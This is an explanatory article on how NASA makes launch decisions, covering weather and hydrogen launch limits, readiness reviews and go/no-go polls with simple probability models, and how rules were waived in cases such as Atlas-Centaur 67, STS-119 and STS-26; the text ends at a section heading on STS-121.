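The temperature and rain limits applied until T-5 minutes, and the lightning limits until T-10 seconds.

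Some of these limits were less precise than they look. NASA would not begin fuelling if the temperature had fallen below 33°F in the previous day, a limit set at the freezing point plus one degree for instrument error. NASA chose it to limit ice and to match the cold day its designers had assumed, which avoided the need for a thermal analysis during the countdown. According to the book, the limit was not based on the tolerance of any particular part. Before the Challenger accident, NASA had no launch limit for the temperature of the booster joints.

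If the air stayed too cold for more than half an hour, the book contained a formula for deciding when the violation had ended. Every five minutes, the formula added up the heat the vehicle had lost below the limit and the heat it had regained from warmer air and daylight. The violation ended when the total became positive, so the team could return to "go" without debating whether the Shuttle had warmed up enough.

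The chapter states that its constraints "shall not be waived". NASA therefore could not use a formal waiver, the usual way around a criterion, but it could still rewrite the rules between launches. Changing the lightning section also required coordination with range safety.

The book also had a "good sense rule", which let the launch director hold at any time for unstable weather, even if no limit was broken. This resembles the Artemis rule on unlisted hazards. The lightning section required "clear and convincing evidence" that the weather met the criteria, so missing data counted against launching.

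### When a hold is worth its cost

The reasoning behind a limit fits in one line. Let x be the reading, p(x) the probability of a failure given that reading, L the loss if the failure happens, and C the cost of delay. The team should hold when

p(x) × L > C

or, equivalently, when p(x) is greater than C/L. If the danger rises with the reading, the right limit is the value of x at which p(x) equals C/L. This assumes that waiting removes the danger. If some of it would remain, only the part that waiting removes belongs in the formula.

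NASA's entries do not contain this calculation, and few people would want to give a crew's lives a dollar value in L. But any fixed limit implies a trade-off of this kind. A limit that stops many launches over a small danger is set as if delay were minor compared with the loss.

**All the numbers in this example are invented.** Losing a rocket and its satellite costs $3 billion and a delay costs $3 million, so C/L is 1 in 1,000. In every 1,000 countdowns, 10 have a leak that would destroy the rocket. A sensor's readings average 7 units when there is such a leak and 4 when there isn't, and in both cases they follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 unit.

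At a reading of 4, the probability of disaster is about one in 9,000 and the expected loss from launching is about $0.3 million, so the team should go. At 5, the probability is about one in 445 and the expected loss is $6.7 million, so the team should hold. The expected loss from launching equals the cost of holding at a reading of about 4.7.

Now suppose the team has no fixed limit and the sensor reads 5 late on launch day. If someone points out that the sensor has read high before and the team halves its estimate of the danger, the expected loss falls to about $3.4 million, which still justifies a hold. If the team keeps its estimate but is embarrassed by another scrub and counts the delay as $6 million instead of $3 million, it should still hold. If it makes both errors, it compares $3.4 million with $6 million and launches. In general, a team that multiplies the probability by a and the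 cost by b holds only when p(x) is greater than (b/a) × C/L. Here b/a is 4, so the team accepts four times as much risk as it should.

Launch-day pressure tends to push both estimates the same way. The drawbacks of a delay are certain and everyone in the room will feel them, while the failure probably won't happen. A team that talks itself out of a hold will usually see a successful launch, and may conclude that the warning was worthless.

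### What margin buys

Engineers can allow for bad estimates and inaccurate instruments by setting the limit below the point where they think danger begins. This prevents some failures but causes more false holds. With the same invented numbers, 1,000 countdowns would give:

| Limit | False holds | Missed failures | Total cost of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 units | 23 | 1.6 | $4,830 million |
| 5 units | 157 | 0.2 | $1,150 million |
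| 4 units | 495 | 0.01 | $1,530 million |

Lowering the limit from 6 to 5 adds about 135 false holds and prevents more than one loss, which is worthwhile given the values assumed for a hold and a loss. Lowering it further to 4 stops half of all sound launches and prevents very few additional losses.

The real figures for lightning also support caution. Roeder and McNamara, in *A Survey Of The Lightning Launch Commit Criteria*, put the cost of a scrub at Cape Canaveral between $150,000 and more than $1 million, depending on the rocket. The Atlas-Centaur that NASA lost to lightning in 1987 cost $78 million, and its satellite cost $83 million. These prices come from different years, but they suggest holding if the chance of a strike that destroys the rocket is greater than somewhere between one in 1,000 and one in 160, though that chance is hard to know. According to the same survey, the lightning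 criteria led to scrubs of nearly 5 percent of launches from the Cape and delays to 35 percent.

False holds can weaken a rule as well as cost money. In 1988 a National Research Council panel warned that overcautious weather rules could force the launch director to issue waivers. Its report, *Sensitivity of the Space Program to Weather Elements*, counted an average of two waivers of launch criteria per Shuttle launch up to then. The panel wanted NASA to measure how the probability of damage, p(x) in the formula, rose with each weather reading, and to base the limits on those measurements. It found only crude figures for some hazards, including the electric fields at which a rocket triggers lightning.

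### Atlas-Centaur 67

On 26 March 1987, fourteen months after Challenger, NASA launched an Atlas-Centaur rocket carrying a military communications satellite through heavy rain and thick cloud. About 48 seconds after liftoff, the rocket triggered a lightning flash to the ground. *The Atlas/Centaur lightning strike incident* traces the failure to a pulse that the current induced in the guidance computer's wiring. According to The Space Review's *Weather and launch failures*, the pulse changed one word in the computer's memory. The engines swung over, the rocket turned sideways, and aerodynamic forces broke it apart. Range safety sent the destruct command about 70 seconds into the flight, when the rocket had probably already mostly broken up.

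UPI (1987) reported that one sensor near the pad measured an electric field of -8,207 volts per metre two minutes before liftoff, and -7,360 at liftoff. A reading of -1,000 was enough to delay a Shuttle launch, but NASA spokesman Hugh Harris said the Atlas-Centaur programme had no such limit. Its only electrical constraint, he said, was a ban on launching if anyone saw lightning within five miles of the pad, and nobody had seen any.

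Jon Busse, who led the investigation, initially agreed that the team had followed the rules. The Los Angeles Times' *Four Lightning Bolts Linked to Electrical Failure on Rocket* quoted him a few days after the accident, before his board's first full meeting. The nearest recorded ground strike in the minutes before launch was 17.8 miles away.

The Space Review disagrees, arguing that the rules were adequate and the team ignored them. It lists other criteria, including a ban on flying through cloud more than 5,000 feet thick if any part of it was at freezing temperature. That limit was meant to prevent electrical discharges. *Atlas Centaur*, an encyclopaedia article and a much weaker source, offers an explanation that would fit both accounts. It says the weather team noticed that the clouds broke a limit but reported this as an ice problem, and NASA's managers discussed the ice and decided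 to launch. If that is right, the rule existed but the people using it had forgotten its purpose. A written rationale under the rule, like those in the Shuttle book, might have saved the rocket.

The way the team gathered evidence made this worse. Bad weather grounded a reconnaissance aircraft, and lightning drove off the helicopters sent to look for it. Reports from passing aircraft conflicted. According to The Space Review, a habit in the launch business at the time was to "take data until you get an answer you like and then stop". The Air Force meteorologist finally told the launch team, "I'm go if you are." His job was to report whether the weather met the criteria, and he had no "go" vote. The Space Review interprets his answer as "I don't know".

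The team was also scattered around the Cape. Air Force leaders sat in the range control centre, NASA's people in the blockhouse and the telemetry centre, and the forecasters in the weather station. NASA had bought the rocket, and the Air Force had bought the satellite for the Navy. General Dynamics, which made the rocket, called the launch a commercial one under its control.

During a launch attempt at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California in the mid-1980s, the winds high above the pad were within limits, so the team did not need to release its optional last weather balloon. But the meteorologist, who was in the control room, sketched the situation for the test director on the back of a countdown manual and said the winds were about to change. The director ordered the balloon, over loud protests that they already had enough data. Fifteen minutes before the planned liftoff, the balloon data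 showed winds 18 percent beyond what the rocket could withstand. The Air Force later gave the meteorologist a medal.

In that case the criteria allowed the launch but a person stopped it, which is the purpose of a good sense rule. The director also looked for evidence that could change a "go" to a "no-go", whereas the Atlas-Centaur team had stopped looking once it had permission.

### How NASA rewrote the lightning rules

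Before lightning struck Apollo 12 in 1969, the only lightning rule was to avoid thunderstorm clouds. NASA learned from the strike that a large rocket can trigger lightning where none would occur naturally. The rocket and its long, hot exhaust plume conduct electricity, so they concentrate the electric field around them until the air breaks down. This can happen in a field 100 times weaker than natural lightning needs. Roeder and McNamara, of the Air Force squadron that forecasts for the Cape, say that eleven of the twelve criteria in force in the mid-2000s protect against triggered lightning.

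After the 1987 accident, studies recommended different rules. NASA and the Air Force set up a committee of outside scientists, now the Lightning Advisory Panel, to reconcile them, and issued a major revision in 1988. That year's draft Shuttle rules already contained the electric field limit of 1,000 volts per metre, the ban on flying through thick cloud and the good sense rule.

Later research loosened some limits and tightened others. In the summer of 1996, a strong electric field reading just after sunrise nearly scrubbed a Shuttle launch under an almost clear sky. Forecasters had seen such readings before, and NASA paid for balloon flights to investigate. The flights showed that the charge lay in a shallow layer of air and could not trigger a lightning strike. NASA then allowed launches at readings up to 1,500 volts per metre in such conditions.

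In another study, aircraft found dangerous electric fields where a cloud's radar echo was close to 5 dBZ (a unit of echo strength). The criteria treated those places as outside the cloud because they set its edge at 10 dBZ. In 2003 the Air Force and NASA moved the edge to 0 dBZ, which left a margin below the worst case they had seen. The same flights led to a looser rule for anvils, the flat clouds that spread from the tops of thunderstorms. Roeder and McNamara estimated that the looser rule would give launch teams about 30 percent more opportunities to launch when anvils were present.

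NASA (2017) turned the criteria into a technical standard for federal launch sites. It still requires clear and convincing evidence, and if it is unclear which criterion applies, operators must apply every one that might. They may not switch off an instrument to appear to meet a requirement. According to the standard, no launch vehicle had triggered or intercepted lightning since the new criteria came into rigorous use after Atlas-Centaur 67.

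That is a good record over three decades, and the rules probably deserve much of the credit. The record cannot show how many of the holds were necessary, since no one tested them by launching anyway. Many were probably unnecessary. Weather Modification History's *triggered lightning avoidance for space launches* explains that instruments on the ground could not measure the electric field high in the clouds, so the criteria had to rely on the type of cloud, which led to a high rate of false alarms.

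### Hydrogen leaks on Artemis

The Artemis countdowns tested a limit on leaking hydrogen. The Moon rocket burns liquid hydrogen, which can leak through gaps too small for almost any other fuel. Most of the leaks were at the fitting where the fuel line joins the base of the rocket.

NASA scrubbed the first Artemis I launch attempt on 29 August 2022 because one engine did not seem to be cooling properly before ignition. Engineers later blamed the temperature sensor. On 3 September, hydrogen built up around a fitting to two or three times the 4 percent limit, and after several attempts to reseat the seal, the launch director scrubbed again. Technicians replaced the seals, and NASA began to load the fuel more gently. On the night of the successful launch, 16 November, another hydrogen leak appeared in a valve at the base of the launch tower, and three people went out to the fuelled rocket to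 tighten the valve's bolts.

The 4 percent limit dated from the Shuttle and is close to the lowest concentration at which hydrogen burns in ordinary air, but the space around the fitting is full of nitrogen. Before Artemis II, engineers reproduced that space in a test and added hydrogen to see when it would ignite. According to John Honeycutt, who chaired the mission management team, the hydrogen would not ignite at 16 percent, and NASA raised the limit to 16 percent.

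NASA changed its estimate of p(x) through an experiment, with no loaded rocket waiting on the pad. This distinguishes the change from the distortion in the worked example, which it resembles because the old limit had just caused a scrub. The wish to avoid more scrubs may still have been one reason for the tests. The new limit was also strict enough to stop a count. In a fuelling rehearsal for Artemis II that began on 2 February 2026, hydrogen went above 16 percent, and the automatic sequencer ended the count at T-5 minutes 15 seconds after a later rise in the leak. NASA gave up its February launch dates and replaced two seals.

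A second rehearsal on 19 February stayed within the limit. Engineers then found a fault in the helium supply to the upper stage, and the rocket had to go back indoors. After repairs to technical problems (Mukherjee, 2026, *Despite Setbacks, NASA Pushes Artemis II Mission Toward Crucial April Launch Window*), it returned to the pad on 20 March. It launched on 1 April at the first attempt.

NASA is changing the hardware for Artemis III, and Aerospace America's *NASA tests redesigned SLS fitting meant to prevent hydrogen leaks* (2026) reports that engineers are testing a connection with two seals.

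## How readiness reviews and go/no-go polls reach a decision

NASA holds a series of reviews that starts before the rocket reaches the pad and ends with polls in the last minutes of the countdown. It uses them to learn from people what the countdown computer's sensors can't measure, such as whether a contractor tested the right material or whether an engineer doubts an analysis.

### From the contractor to the pad

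The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident described the Shuttle's readiness reviews as running at ascending levels, beginning with the contractors. Each organisation certified its own part, and the level above reviewed the result. Bill Readdy, then NASA's head of space flight, took reporters through the sequence in March 2003, in a briefing described by Cowing (2003), in *NASA Runs the Press Gauntlet*:

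| When | Meeting | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Before each major move of the Shuttle on the ground | Processing reviews | Hear open issues from every group involved |
| Before the Flight Readiness Review | Reviews of each element, then the programme manager's review | Prepare each part's case for flight |
| Two weeks before launch | Flight Readiness Review | Decide whether the mission is ready to fly |
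| One or two days before launch | Mission Management Team review | Deal with open paperwork, waivers and unresolved problems |
| Twelve hours before launch | Tanking meeting | Resolve whatever is left, or do not fuel |

A "go" at the Flight Readiness Review could be conditional. *Agency FRR change to NET Feb 19 for STS-119* (Bergin, 2009) reports that departments normally approved a flight "pending closure of open work". This kept a launch on schedule while engineers finished routine tasks, but it also left unanswered questions to later meetings, which had less time to answer them. The tanking meeting was the safeguard, since NASA would not fuel the Shuttle with an item unresolved.

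Under NASA's current rules for flights on private spacecraft, set out in the *Crew Transportation System Certification of Flight Readiness Plan* (2021), the company certifies its own spacecraft and NASA approves the evidence. The evidence must show that the company built and tested the craft within approved limits, that the mission stays within what NASA has certified the craft to do, and that the staff are trained. By signing, each NASA office that endorses the flight attests that it has completed the specific tasks behind its endorsement, a claim that is easier to check than general confidence.

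### The launch poll, step by step

Kennedy Space Center's *Shuttle Countdown* (2011), a procedure of more than 1,600 pages, scripts the final poll line by line. The poll took place during the planned hold at T-9 minutes, about 15 minutes before liftoff, and had three parts.

The NASA test director began the poll by asking twelve stations on the launch team's voice channel to verify that they were "ready to resume Count and Go for Launch". The script first lists the test conductors for the orbiter, for the tank and boosters, and for the payload, followed by the launch computers, the flight director in Houston and the local tracking station. It then lists the managers of ground support, the safety console, the Shuttle project engineer, the landing and recovery director, the range and, last, the Shuttle's commander on board. The test director then told the launch director that the launch team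 was ready to proceed.

Next, the Shuttle's operations manager polled the Mission Management Team on a separate channel, using a list of 23 entries. Lockheed Martin, which built the external tank, comes first, followed by the NASA manager responsible for the tank. For the boosters and main engines, the company also comes before the NASA manager. Further down are the engineering directors of three NASA centres, the head of flight crew operations and the commander of the Air Force wing that ran the range. The Shuttle's safety manager is last.

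The launch director then made the last checks. Kennedy's own engineers, its safety staff and the payload launch manager each had to confirm that they had "no constraint to Launch". The launch director also verified that the forecast met the weather criteria and that the operations manager agreed. The launch director then told the test director to proceed, and the clock restarted a few minutes later.

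A "go" in this poll meant only that the speaker's own area was ready for the next phase, not that the flight would succeed. The payload test conductor's "go", for example, did not cover the engines.

A single "no-go" kept the countdown clock stopped. The poll took place during a hold, so an objector did not have to interrupt anything, and the procedure included a step for extending the hold. The team could then work on the problem until the launch window closed. A "no-go" was not an absolute veto, because managers could decide that the objection had been answered or that the risk was acceptable, and the launch director gave the order to proceed.

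The same procedure also includes a weaker check. During the hold at T-20 minutes, the orbiter's engineers confirmed that the right programs were running and were to report "only if any discrepancies". Reporting only discrepancies saves time when the right answer is on a printed list, but silence could also mean that an engineer has stopped paying attention or that a headset has failed. The final poll avoids this problem by requiring an answer from every station.

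### Polls above the Moon and on its surface

The flight director's polls were shorter. According to *The First Lunar Landing* (Jones, 1995), Gene Kranz began his poll for the Apollo 11 descent a little over five minutes before engine ignition. He asked eight controllers, starting with the retrofire, flight dynamics and guidance officers and ending with the flight surgeon. All eight answered "go", and the capsule communicator, Charlie Duke, called the crew about eighteen seconds after the poll began.

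Delivering the answer took longer than reaching it. The radio link to the lander was so poor that Duke began his call with "If you read". Michael Collins relayed the message from the command module, and Buzz Aldrin confirmed it to Houston 49 seconds after Duke's first call.

No contractor or headquarters manager took part in this poll. They had already given their views when NASA wrote the flight rules, and the controllers now had to judge whether the spacecraft was within those rules. The controllers also couldn't stop the clock, because the lander's orbit was carrying it towards the point where the descent had to begin. After a "no-go", the lander would have passed that point with its engine off.

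After touchdown, the controllers voted "stay" or "no-stay", since a crew on the Moon might have taken "go" as an order to leave. The Apollo 11 Lunar Surface Journal records Duke telling the crew "You are Stay for T2" about six minutes after the landing. T2 was the second planned time for an early liftoff. A "no-stay" meant firing an engine at once and giving up the mission, while a "no-go" before launch kept the rocket on the ground, so the controllers had reason to want stronger evidence for a "no-stay" than a launch team needs for a "no-go".

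The flight controllers who voted unanimously for the descent also missed that the lander was about three miles further along its path than planned. The navigation estimate did not include the small pushes that had put it there. Kranz later mainly blamed air left in the tunnel between the two spacecraft, which pushed them apart when they undocked. Jerry Bostick, one of his flight dynamics officers, thought gaps in NASA's knowledge of the Moon's uneven gravity also contributed. On later missions, mission control took a go/no-go on the tunnel pressure before letting the crew undock.

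### What a poll can detect

Suppose that n people each have a probability q of catching a certain fault, and that whether one catches it has no bearing on whether another does. The probability that all of them miss it is

(1 − q)ⁿ

Suppose q, each person's chance of catching the fault, is 0.2 (an illustrative figure). One person then misses the fault 80 percent of the time, but twelve people all miss it only about 7 percent of the time. A group can therefore be good at catching faults even if its members individually are not, provided they work independently and all have the relevant data.

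Those conditions often fail. If only k of the n people have the data, the probability of a miss is (1 − q)ᵏ. If each person who catches the fault reports it with probability s, the probability that nobody reports it is (1 − qs)ⁿ. If a shared mistake, such as a faulty test that everyone relies on, hides the fault from the whole group with probability c, the probability of a miss is c + (1 − c)(1 − q)ⁿ, which is at least c however many people vote.

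With twelve voters and q still at 0.2, the formulas give:

| Situation | Chance that the poll misses the fault |
|---|---|
| All twelve have the data and speak up | 7% |
| All have the data and are independent, but there is a 10% chance of a shared mistake | 16% |
| All have the data, but those who catch the fault mention it half the time | 28% |
| Three of the twelve have the data | 51% |
| One of the twelve has the data | 80% |

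The Shuttle's launch poll was usually near the bottom of this table. Its twelve stations each covered a different area, so for most faults only one or two people had the data. The poll was a good way to make sure nobody had forgotten an area, but it provided little double-checking. Pairing each contractor with a NASA manager helped only if the manager had looked at more than the contractor's own charts.

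The double-checking had to happen earlier, in the reviews, where people from many organisations saw the same evidence. NASA's rules for private spacecraft also address shared mistakes. NASA reviews the company's evidence in lower-risk areas, but may run a joint analysis or build independent models where the risk is higher.

Rank mainly affects s, the chance that people say what they know. An engineer whose manager has just said "go" can only disagree by contradicting that manager. If the person chairing the meeting seems to have decided, everyone may keep quiet for the same reason, and adding more people won't help. The order of the management poll gave some protection, since a contractor answered before the NASA manager who oversaw its work. The Shuttle's safety manager was in a harder position because they answered last. An objection at that point could mean disagreeing with 22 people,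 though the safety manager had also heard any doubts the others raised.

Adding voters also makes a false objection more likely. If each person wrongly says "no-go" in 1 percent of countdowns, a poll of 12 people will have at least one false objection 11 percent of the time, and a poll of 35 will have one 30 percent of the time. This is a reason to treat a "no-go" as the start of a discussion rather than as an automatic scrub.

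People may also check less carefully when they know that others are checking. Twenty-three people who each catch the fault with probability 0.1 will all miss it 9 percent of the time, slightly more often than twelve people who each catch it with probability 0.2. NASA safety training slides, citing the agency's former safety chief Bryan O'Connor, say that people can share responsibility but not accountability. Giving each station its own area is a sensible defence, because nobody else will answer for that area.

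### Changes after Challenger and Columbia

Before the loss of Challenger in 1986, according to Readdy, NASA held the Flight Readiness Review as a teleconference that people attended informally and nobody recorded. The sequence of reviews and an agenda already existed. The agenda, shown on a slide at a hearing of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, included safety, changes to the list of critical items, parts that did not meet requirements, and unfinished unplanned work. Yet the managers who approved the launch never heard that the booster contractor's engineers had objected to it the night before.

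NASA then required people to attend in person, recorded the meetings and made the head of safety a co-chair. At the end of each meeting, the chairs polled the whole room for outstanding issues. NASA also gave astronauts a larger role. Logsdon writes in *Return to Flight* that NASA put Richard Truly, a former Shuttle commander, in charge of the recovery less than a month after the Challenger accident. Readdy, a member of the first astronaut class selected after Challenger, told reporters that astronauts, whom he called "the ultimate stakeholders", now took part in almost every review.

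These changes were sensible. An astronaut in the room makes it harder to treat a risk as abstract, although astronauts also want to fly. But Readdy was speaking a month after NASA lost Columbia under the reformed system. The reforms had focused on the decision to launch, while NASA mishandled Columbia's damage in meetings during the flight.

The Columbia accident investigators recommended an independent technical authority, in which engineers and safety specialists would report separately from the programme managers responsible for cost and schedule. A programme manager could then not simply overrule an engineer, and disagreements could go to more senior officials. *NPR 7120 5D*, NASA's rules for managing space flight programmes, included this process among its basic requirements. On commercial crew flights, the technical authorities now sign the readiness statements alongside the programme,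 and the certification plan has a section on "formal dissents" (called "dissenting opinions" until a revision in January 2021).

NASA's leaders also began to ask for disagreement more directly. *Good Team Design* (Hoffman, 2013) describes a 2009 Shuttle review with more than a hundred people in one room. The main decision-makers sat at a long central table, surrounded by rows of seats grouped by organisation, and everyone could see the same three screens. After each critical phase, the leaders paused and looked around the room for comments, then asked each person at the table for theirs. Such a pause takes very little time and lets a junior engineer speak without having to interrupt.

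Dissenters at a readiness review could not veto a launch. In 2006 NASA launched a Shuttle even though its chief engineer and chief safety officer had both voted "no-go."

### STS-119: a review that ended in "no-go"

The review Hoffman watched was for STS-119, Discovery's flight to deliver solar arrays to the International Space Station. When Endeavour launched on the previous mission, in November 2008, controllers saw an unexpected rise in the hydrogen flowing from one of the main engines. An X-ray in December showed damage to a poppet, a tapered plug that regulates the flow through a valve, and inspectors found that a piece had broken off.

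The other valves had compensated, and Endeavour was never in visible trouble. But a fragment could in principle puncture the line that carried hydrogen to the external tank and release the gas into the engine compartment. NASA could not easily replace the valves, because only twelve flight-certified ones existed and nobody had made any for years. Engineers had to polish a poppet to see small cracks under a microscope, and polishing invalidated its flight certification.

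*Getting to “Yes”* (Kohut and Cohen, 2013) describes the three Flight Readiness Reviews it took to approve the flight. At the first, on 3 February 2009, engineers from Johnson Space Center said they did not understand the gas flow well enough to estimate how likely another break was. NASA delayed the launch and ordered tests in which engineers fired fragments into copies of the pipework.

The second review, on 20 February, lasted thirteen or fourteen hours. The Shuttle programme brought a written recommendation to accept the risk and fly, according to NASASpaceflight's *STS-119* (2009), while several participants came intending to dissent. Results were still arriving during the meeting, and a chart of safety margins had entries marked "TBD". Then Gene Grush, one of the engineers, learned in a phone call from Stennis Space Center in Mississippi that the test team there had used the wrong material,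 and he had to tell the meeting. The material's fragments were softer than a real piece of poppet, so the pipe's survival was weaker evidence of safety than everyone had thought.

That call illustrates the formulas above most clearly. More than a hundred people had been evaluating the same flawed test, and another hundred would not have found the flaw by looking at the charts. The people at Stennis knew the missing fact, and it reached the vote because they told Grush and he repeated it.

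Bill Gerstenmaier, who chaired the review, then described how a delay would affect the station and the Shuttle schedule. If Discovery did not launch by about mid-March, it would have to wait until April because of a Russian Soyuz flight. Some participants heard this as pressure, others as useful context. He gave the groups forty minutes to confer among themselves before he polled them. This probably helped the doubters, because an engineer could test an objection on colleagues before the whole organisation presented it. It also meant that the votes came from a few organisations rather than from a hundred people judging independently.

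The engineering and safety organisations and some of the centre directors said "no-go". Harwood (2009) reports in *Shuttle launch put on hold* that Gerstenmaier and the Shuttle programme manager, John Shannon, were in the minority in favouring launch, and no launch date was set. Joyce Seriale-Grush, another participant, said on the way out that "people listened to us. It didn't always used to be that way."

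NASA published *Getting to “Yes”* in its own magazine and had reason to tell a flattering story, but Harwood's report from the same evening supports the main point, that the two managers with the most at stake in the schedule lost the argument and accepted the result. Neither account shows that the vote prevented an accident. Only one valve had failed this way in 124 Shuttle flights, and Discovery might well have flown safely in February. The decision was still reasonable, because the central test had just lost much of its value and a delay would last only weeks.

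Engineers used the time to find a way around the polishing problem. They had dismissed a method that uses electric currents to find cracks because the probe was too large for the valve. Charles Bryson, an engineer at Marshall Space Flight Center, tried it anyway and got promising results. He and a team from Johnson used more sensitive equipment to develop a consistent way to inspect unpolished poppets. Other evidence suggested that small cracks grew slowly, so a poppet that passed the inspection was unlikely to break during a single flight.

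The third review, on 6 March, approved the launch. O'Connor, then NASA's safety chief, said that by then people knew the problem and the limits of their knowledge, so nobody could object with "I'm uncomfortable because I don't understand". A hydrogen leak in an unrelated vent line caused another short delay, and Discovery launched on 15 March.

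## How rules are waived or overridden

In February 2009, NASA's engineers and safety staff opposed launching Discovery, and the managers who wanted to fly accepted a delay. At other times NASA has gone ahead even though a measurement was outside its limit, a part did not meet its requirement, or senior officials had voted "no-go". Its procedures allow this in several ways, depending on how much time there is.

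### Ways to depart from a rule

The cleanest way to override a rule is to change it before the flight, as NASA did when it raised the Artemis hydrogen limit from 4 to 16 percent after a test. Everyone then works to the new limit, and engineers can check the reasoning without the pressure of a countdown. But people who want to proceed may rewrite any rule that gets in their way. The same concern applies when AI companies revise their own safety frameworks.

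A waiver leaves the rule in force but permits an exception. Hale (2005), in *NASA Internal Memo From Wayne Hale*, described how he handled waivers as the Shuttle's deputy programme manager. Anyone who found a departure from a requirement had to report it. If the report led to a waiver request, Hale asked three questions in this order:

1. Can the team bring the hardware back into line with the requirement?
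2. If that is impractical, do tests and analysis show that the hardware is safe, at least for a limited time?
3. Is the requirement itself too strict or out of date?

Hale also consulted the Independent Technical Authority, the engineers outside the programme's chain of command. Schedule trouble could not be the main reason for a waiver. It makes sense to ask last whether the requirement itself is wrong, because Hale found that it very seldom was, and a team that started with that question could justify waiving almost any requirement.

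There may be no time for this late in a countdown, so the Apollo mission director could downgrade a mandatory item on the spot. In flight, the flight director and the commander could depart from the rules on their own authority. But NASA's Apollo 11 rules still required people to tell the mission director about every recommendation to change the rules, the objectives or the flight plan.

### John Glenn's retrorocket pack, 1962

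On 20 February 1962, John Glenn became the first American to orbit the Earth. As he began his second orbit, an engineer at Cape Canaveral noticed a signal that the capsule's heat shield had come loose. The shield was designed to drop a few feet shortly before splashdown, extending a bag that cushioned the landing. If the shield was already loose, only the straps of the retrorocket pack were holding it in place. Glenn would normally have jettisoned this pack once its rockets had slowed the capsule for re-entry.

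The controllers had about three hours to decide whether John Glenn should keep his capsule's retrorocket pack on during reentry. Max Faget, the capsule's designer, agreed that the pack could hold the heat shield on, but warned that any unburned fuel might explode in the heat. Flight director Christopher Kraft feared that the pack would make the capsule tumble and burn up, according to AmericaSpace's *'Just a Normal Day'* (2017).

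The choice comes down to three probabilities. Let p be the probability that the shield was loose, h the probability that the pack would hold a loose shield in place, and r the probability that keeping the pack would itself destroy the capsule. If r is small, keeping the pack was safer when

p × h > r

Nobody had a good estimate of any of the three, but the controllers looked for evidence. On the last orbit they asked Glenn to set the landing-bag switch to automatic, which would turn on a light if the shield had deployed. No light came on, and he had heard no banging, so p was probably lower than they had feared. All three rockets then fired, which removed Faget's main worry and lowered r. Even then, the specialists who monitored the capsule's systems wanted Glenn to drop the pack, while those who analysed the data wanted him to keep it.

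Glenn kept the pack and landed safely. Engineers later found a loose stem on a switch, which had probably caused a false signal. For the next flight they rewired the system so that two switches had to close before it registered a deployment.

Accounts differ on how Kraft came to agree. AmericaSpace reports that Faget and Walt Williams, the operations director, persuaded him, though he still felt that the "cure" could be worse than the "disease". According to the encyclopaedia article *Chris Kraft*, he vowed after the flight that nobody outside mission control would overrule him again. This experience probably contributed to the wide authority that the Apollo rules gave the flight director.

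The controllers should have told Glenn why he had to keep the pack, which would have taken a few seconds. When the Texas ground station gave him the instruction, he asked for the reason. The reply, according to the radio transcript in Spacelog's *Phase 5*, was "Not at this time; this is the judgment of Cape Flight." Glenn had already guessed the problem from the questions about his switches, but as burning chunks flew past his window, he still had to wonder whether they came from the pack or the shield.

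### The upper winds of 1988

The Shuttle's first flight after the Challenger accident was STS-26, on 29 September 1988. That morning the winds high above the Cape were much lighter than those programmed into the flight software. NASASpaceflight reports that flying through them would have overloaded two panels on the front edges of Discovery's wings. Reprogramming the computers would have taken two days.

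NASA had expected the problem, and engineers rechecked the limits overnight. They found that the panels were slightly thicker, and therefore stronger, than earlier calculations had assumed. The observed winds were still just outside the recalculated limits, so NASA approved a waiver that allowed a launch if the winds came within them. The winds did so at 11:15 a.m., and Discovery lifted off 22 minutes later, after a wind delay of 1 hour 38 minutes.

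Tom Utsman, the deputy director of Kennedy Space Center, said the waiver was "not a result of judgment, but the result of a refined engineering analysis". He overstated the case, since someone had to judge that the overnight analysis was reliable. But the waiver replaced one limit with another, and NASA kept Discovery on the ground until the winds met the new limit.

A recalculation is less reliable when a launch depends on it, because people are less likely to look for mistakes in a result they wanted. Joseph Sutter, a member of the panel that advises NASA on safety, called the issue "a very small matter" and said that NASA was under too much scrutiny to make mistakes, but his confidence in the people involved is no substitute for checking their numbers.

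The same countdown included a simpler departure from the rules. Two minutes before liftoff, the crew closed their visors and oxygen began to flow into their suits. This raised the cabin pressure slightly and broke a launch commit criterion, so the sequencer requested a hold at T-31 seconds. The launch team had expected this and cleared the error, and the count continued.

After Challenger, NASA had decided to restrict late waivers to cases like this. It planned a cutoff, probably five minutes before launch, after which nobody could waive a criterion unless a procedure for that case already existed. This policy appears in the National Research Council's *Post-Challenger Evaluation of Space Shuttle Risk Assessment and Management* (1988), an audit that the Challenger commission had recommended.

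### The fuel sensor waiver of 2006

The Shuttle's external tank had four sensors that could shut the main engines down before the liquid hydrogen ran out, because running an engine dry can destroy it. A sensor that failed "wet" would keep showing fuel in an empty tank. Sensor faults appeared during a fuelling test in April 2005 and again during a countdown that July, which NASA scrubbed.

NASA had still not confirmed the cause when it was preparing the next mission, STS-121, for July 2006. It replaced the tank's hydrogen sensors because many seemed to come from a bad batch. It also wrote a waiver in case the problem returned, which Bergin describes in *Waiver issued in event of ECO sensor failure*. The waiver covered one sensor failing wet, which engineers would investigate by sending test commands. On a second launch attempt, the team could launch if the same sensor failed wet again or if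 none failed, and had to scrub otherwise.

An engineering group at Johnson Space Center objected in writing. It wanted all four sensors working unless engineers could trace the fault to a specific electronics box. Both sides gave similar estimates of the risk of losing the Shuttle if it flew with three working sensors and the cause of the fault unknown. The waiver's supporters put the risk below one in 1,000, and the objectors put it at about one in 1,000. The objectors said it would drop to about one in a million if engineers could rule out a common cause.

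To see why a common cause matters so much, suppose each of the three remaining sensors has a small probability q of failing wet, independently of the others. The waiver's authors were concerned about two more failures, which have a probability of about

3q²

If q is one in 1,000 (an illustrative figure), the risk is three in a million. But if a hidden fault in shared wiring has probability c of disabling two more sensors, the risk is at least c, however reliable each sensor is. The danger arises only if the engines also need the cutoff during that flight, which lowers both figures.

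The two sides also disagreed about what a second attempt would show. The waiver's rationale was that more time and another fuelling would increase confidence in the other sensors. The objectors cited new data on faulty crimped joints, whose electrical resistance could change unpredictably from one fuelling to the next. If such a joint was the cause, three good readings on the second day would be weak evidence that the sensors would work in flight.

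A proper search for the cause required draining the tank, opening the aft compartment and giving up the July launch window. NASA had lost two Shuttles in 114 flights, so an extra risk of one in 1,000 was comparatively small, and accepting it was defensible. But the estimate was much less certain than it looked, because it depended on a fault that nobody had identified.

### STS-121: flying over two "no-go" votes

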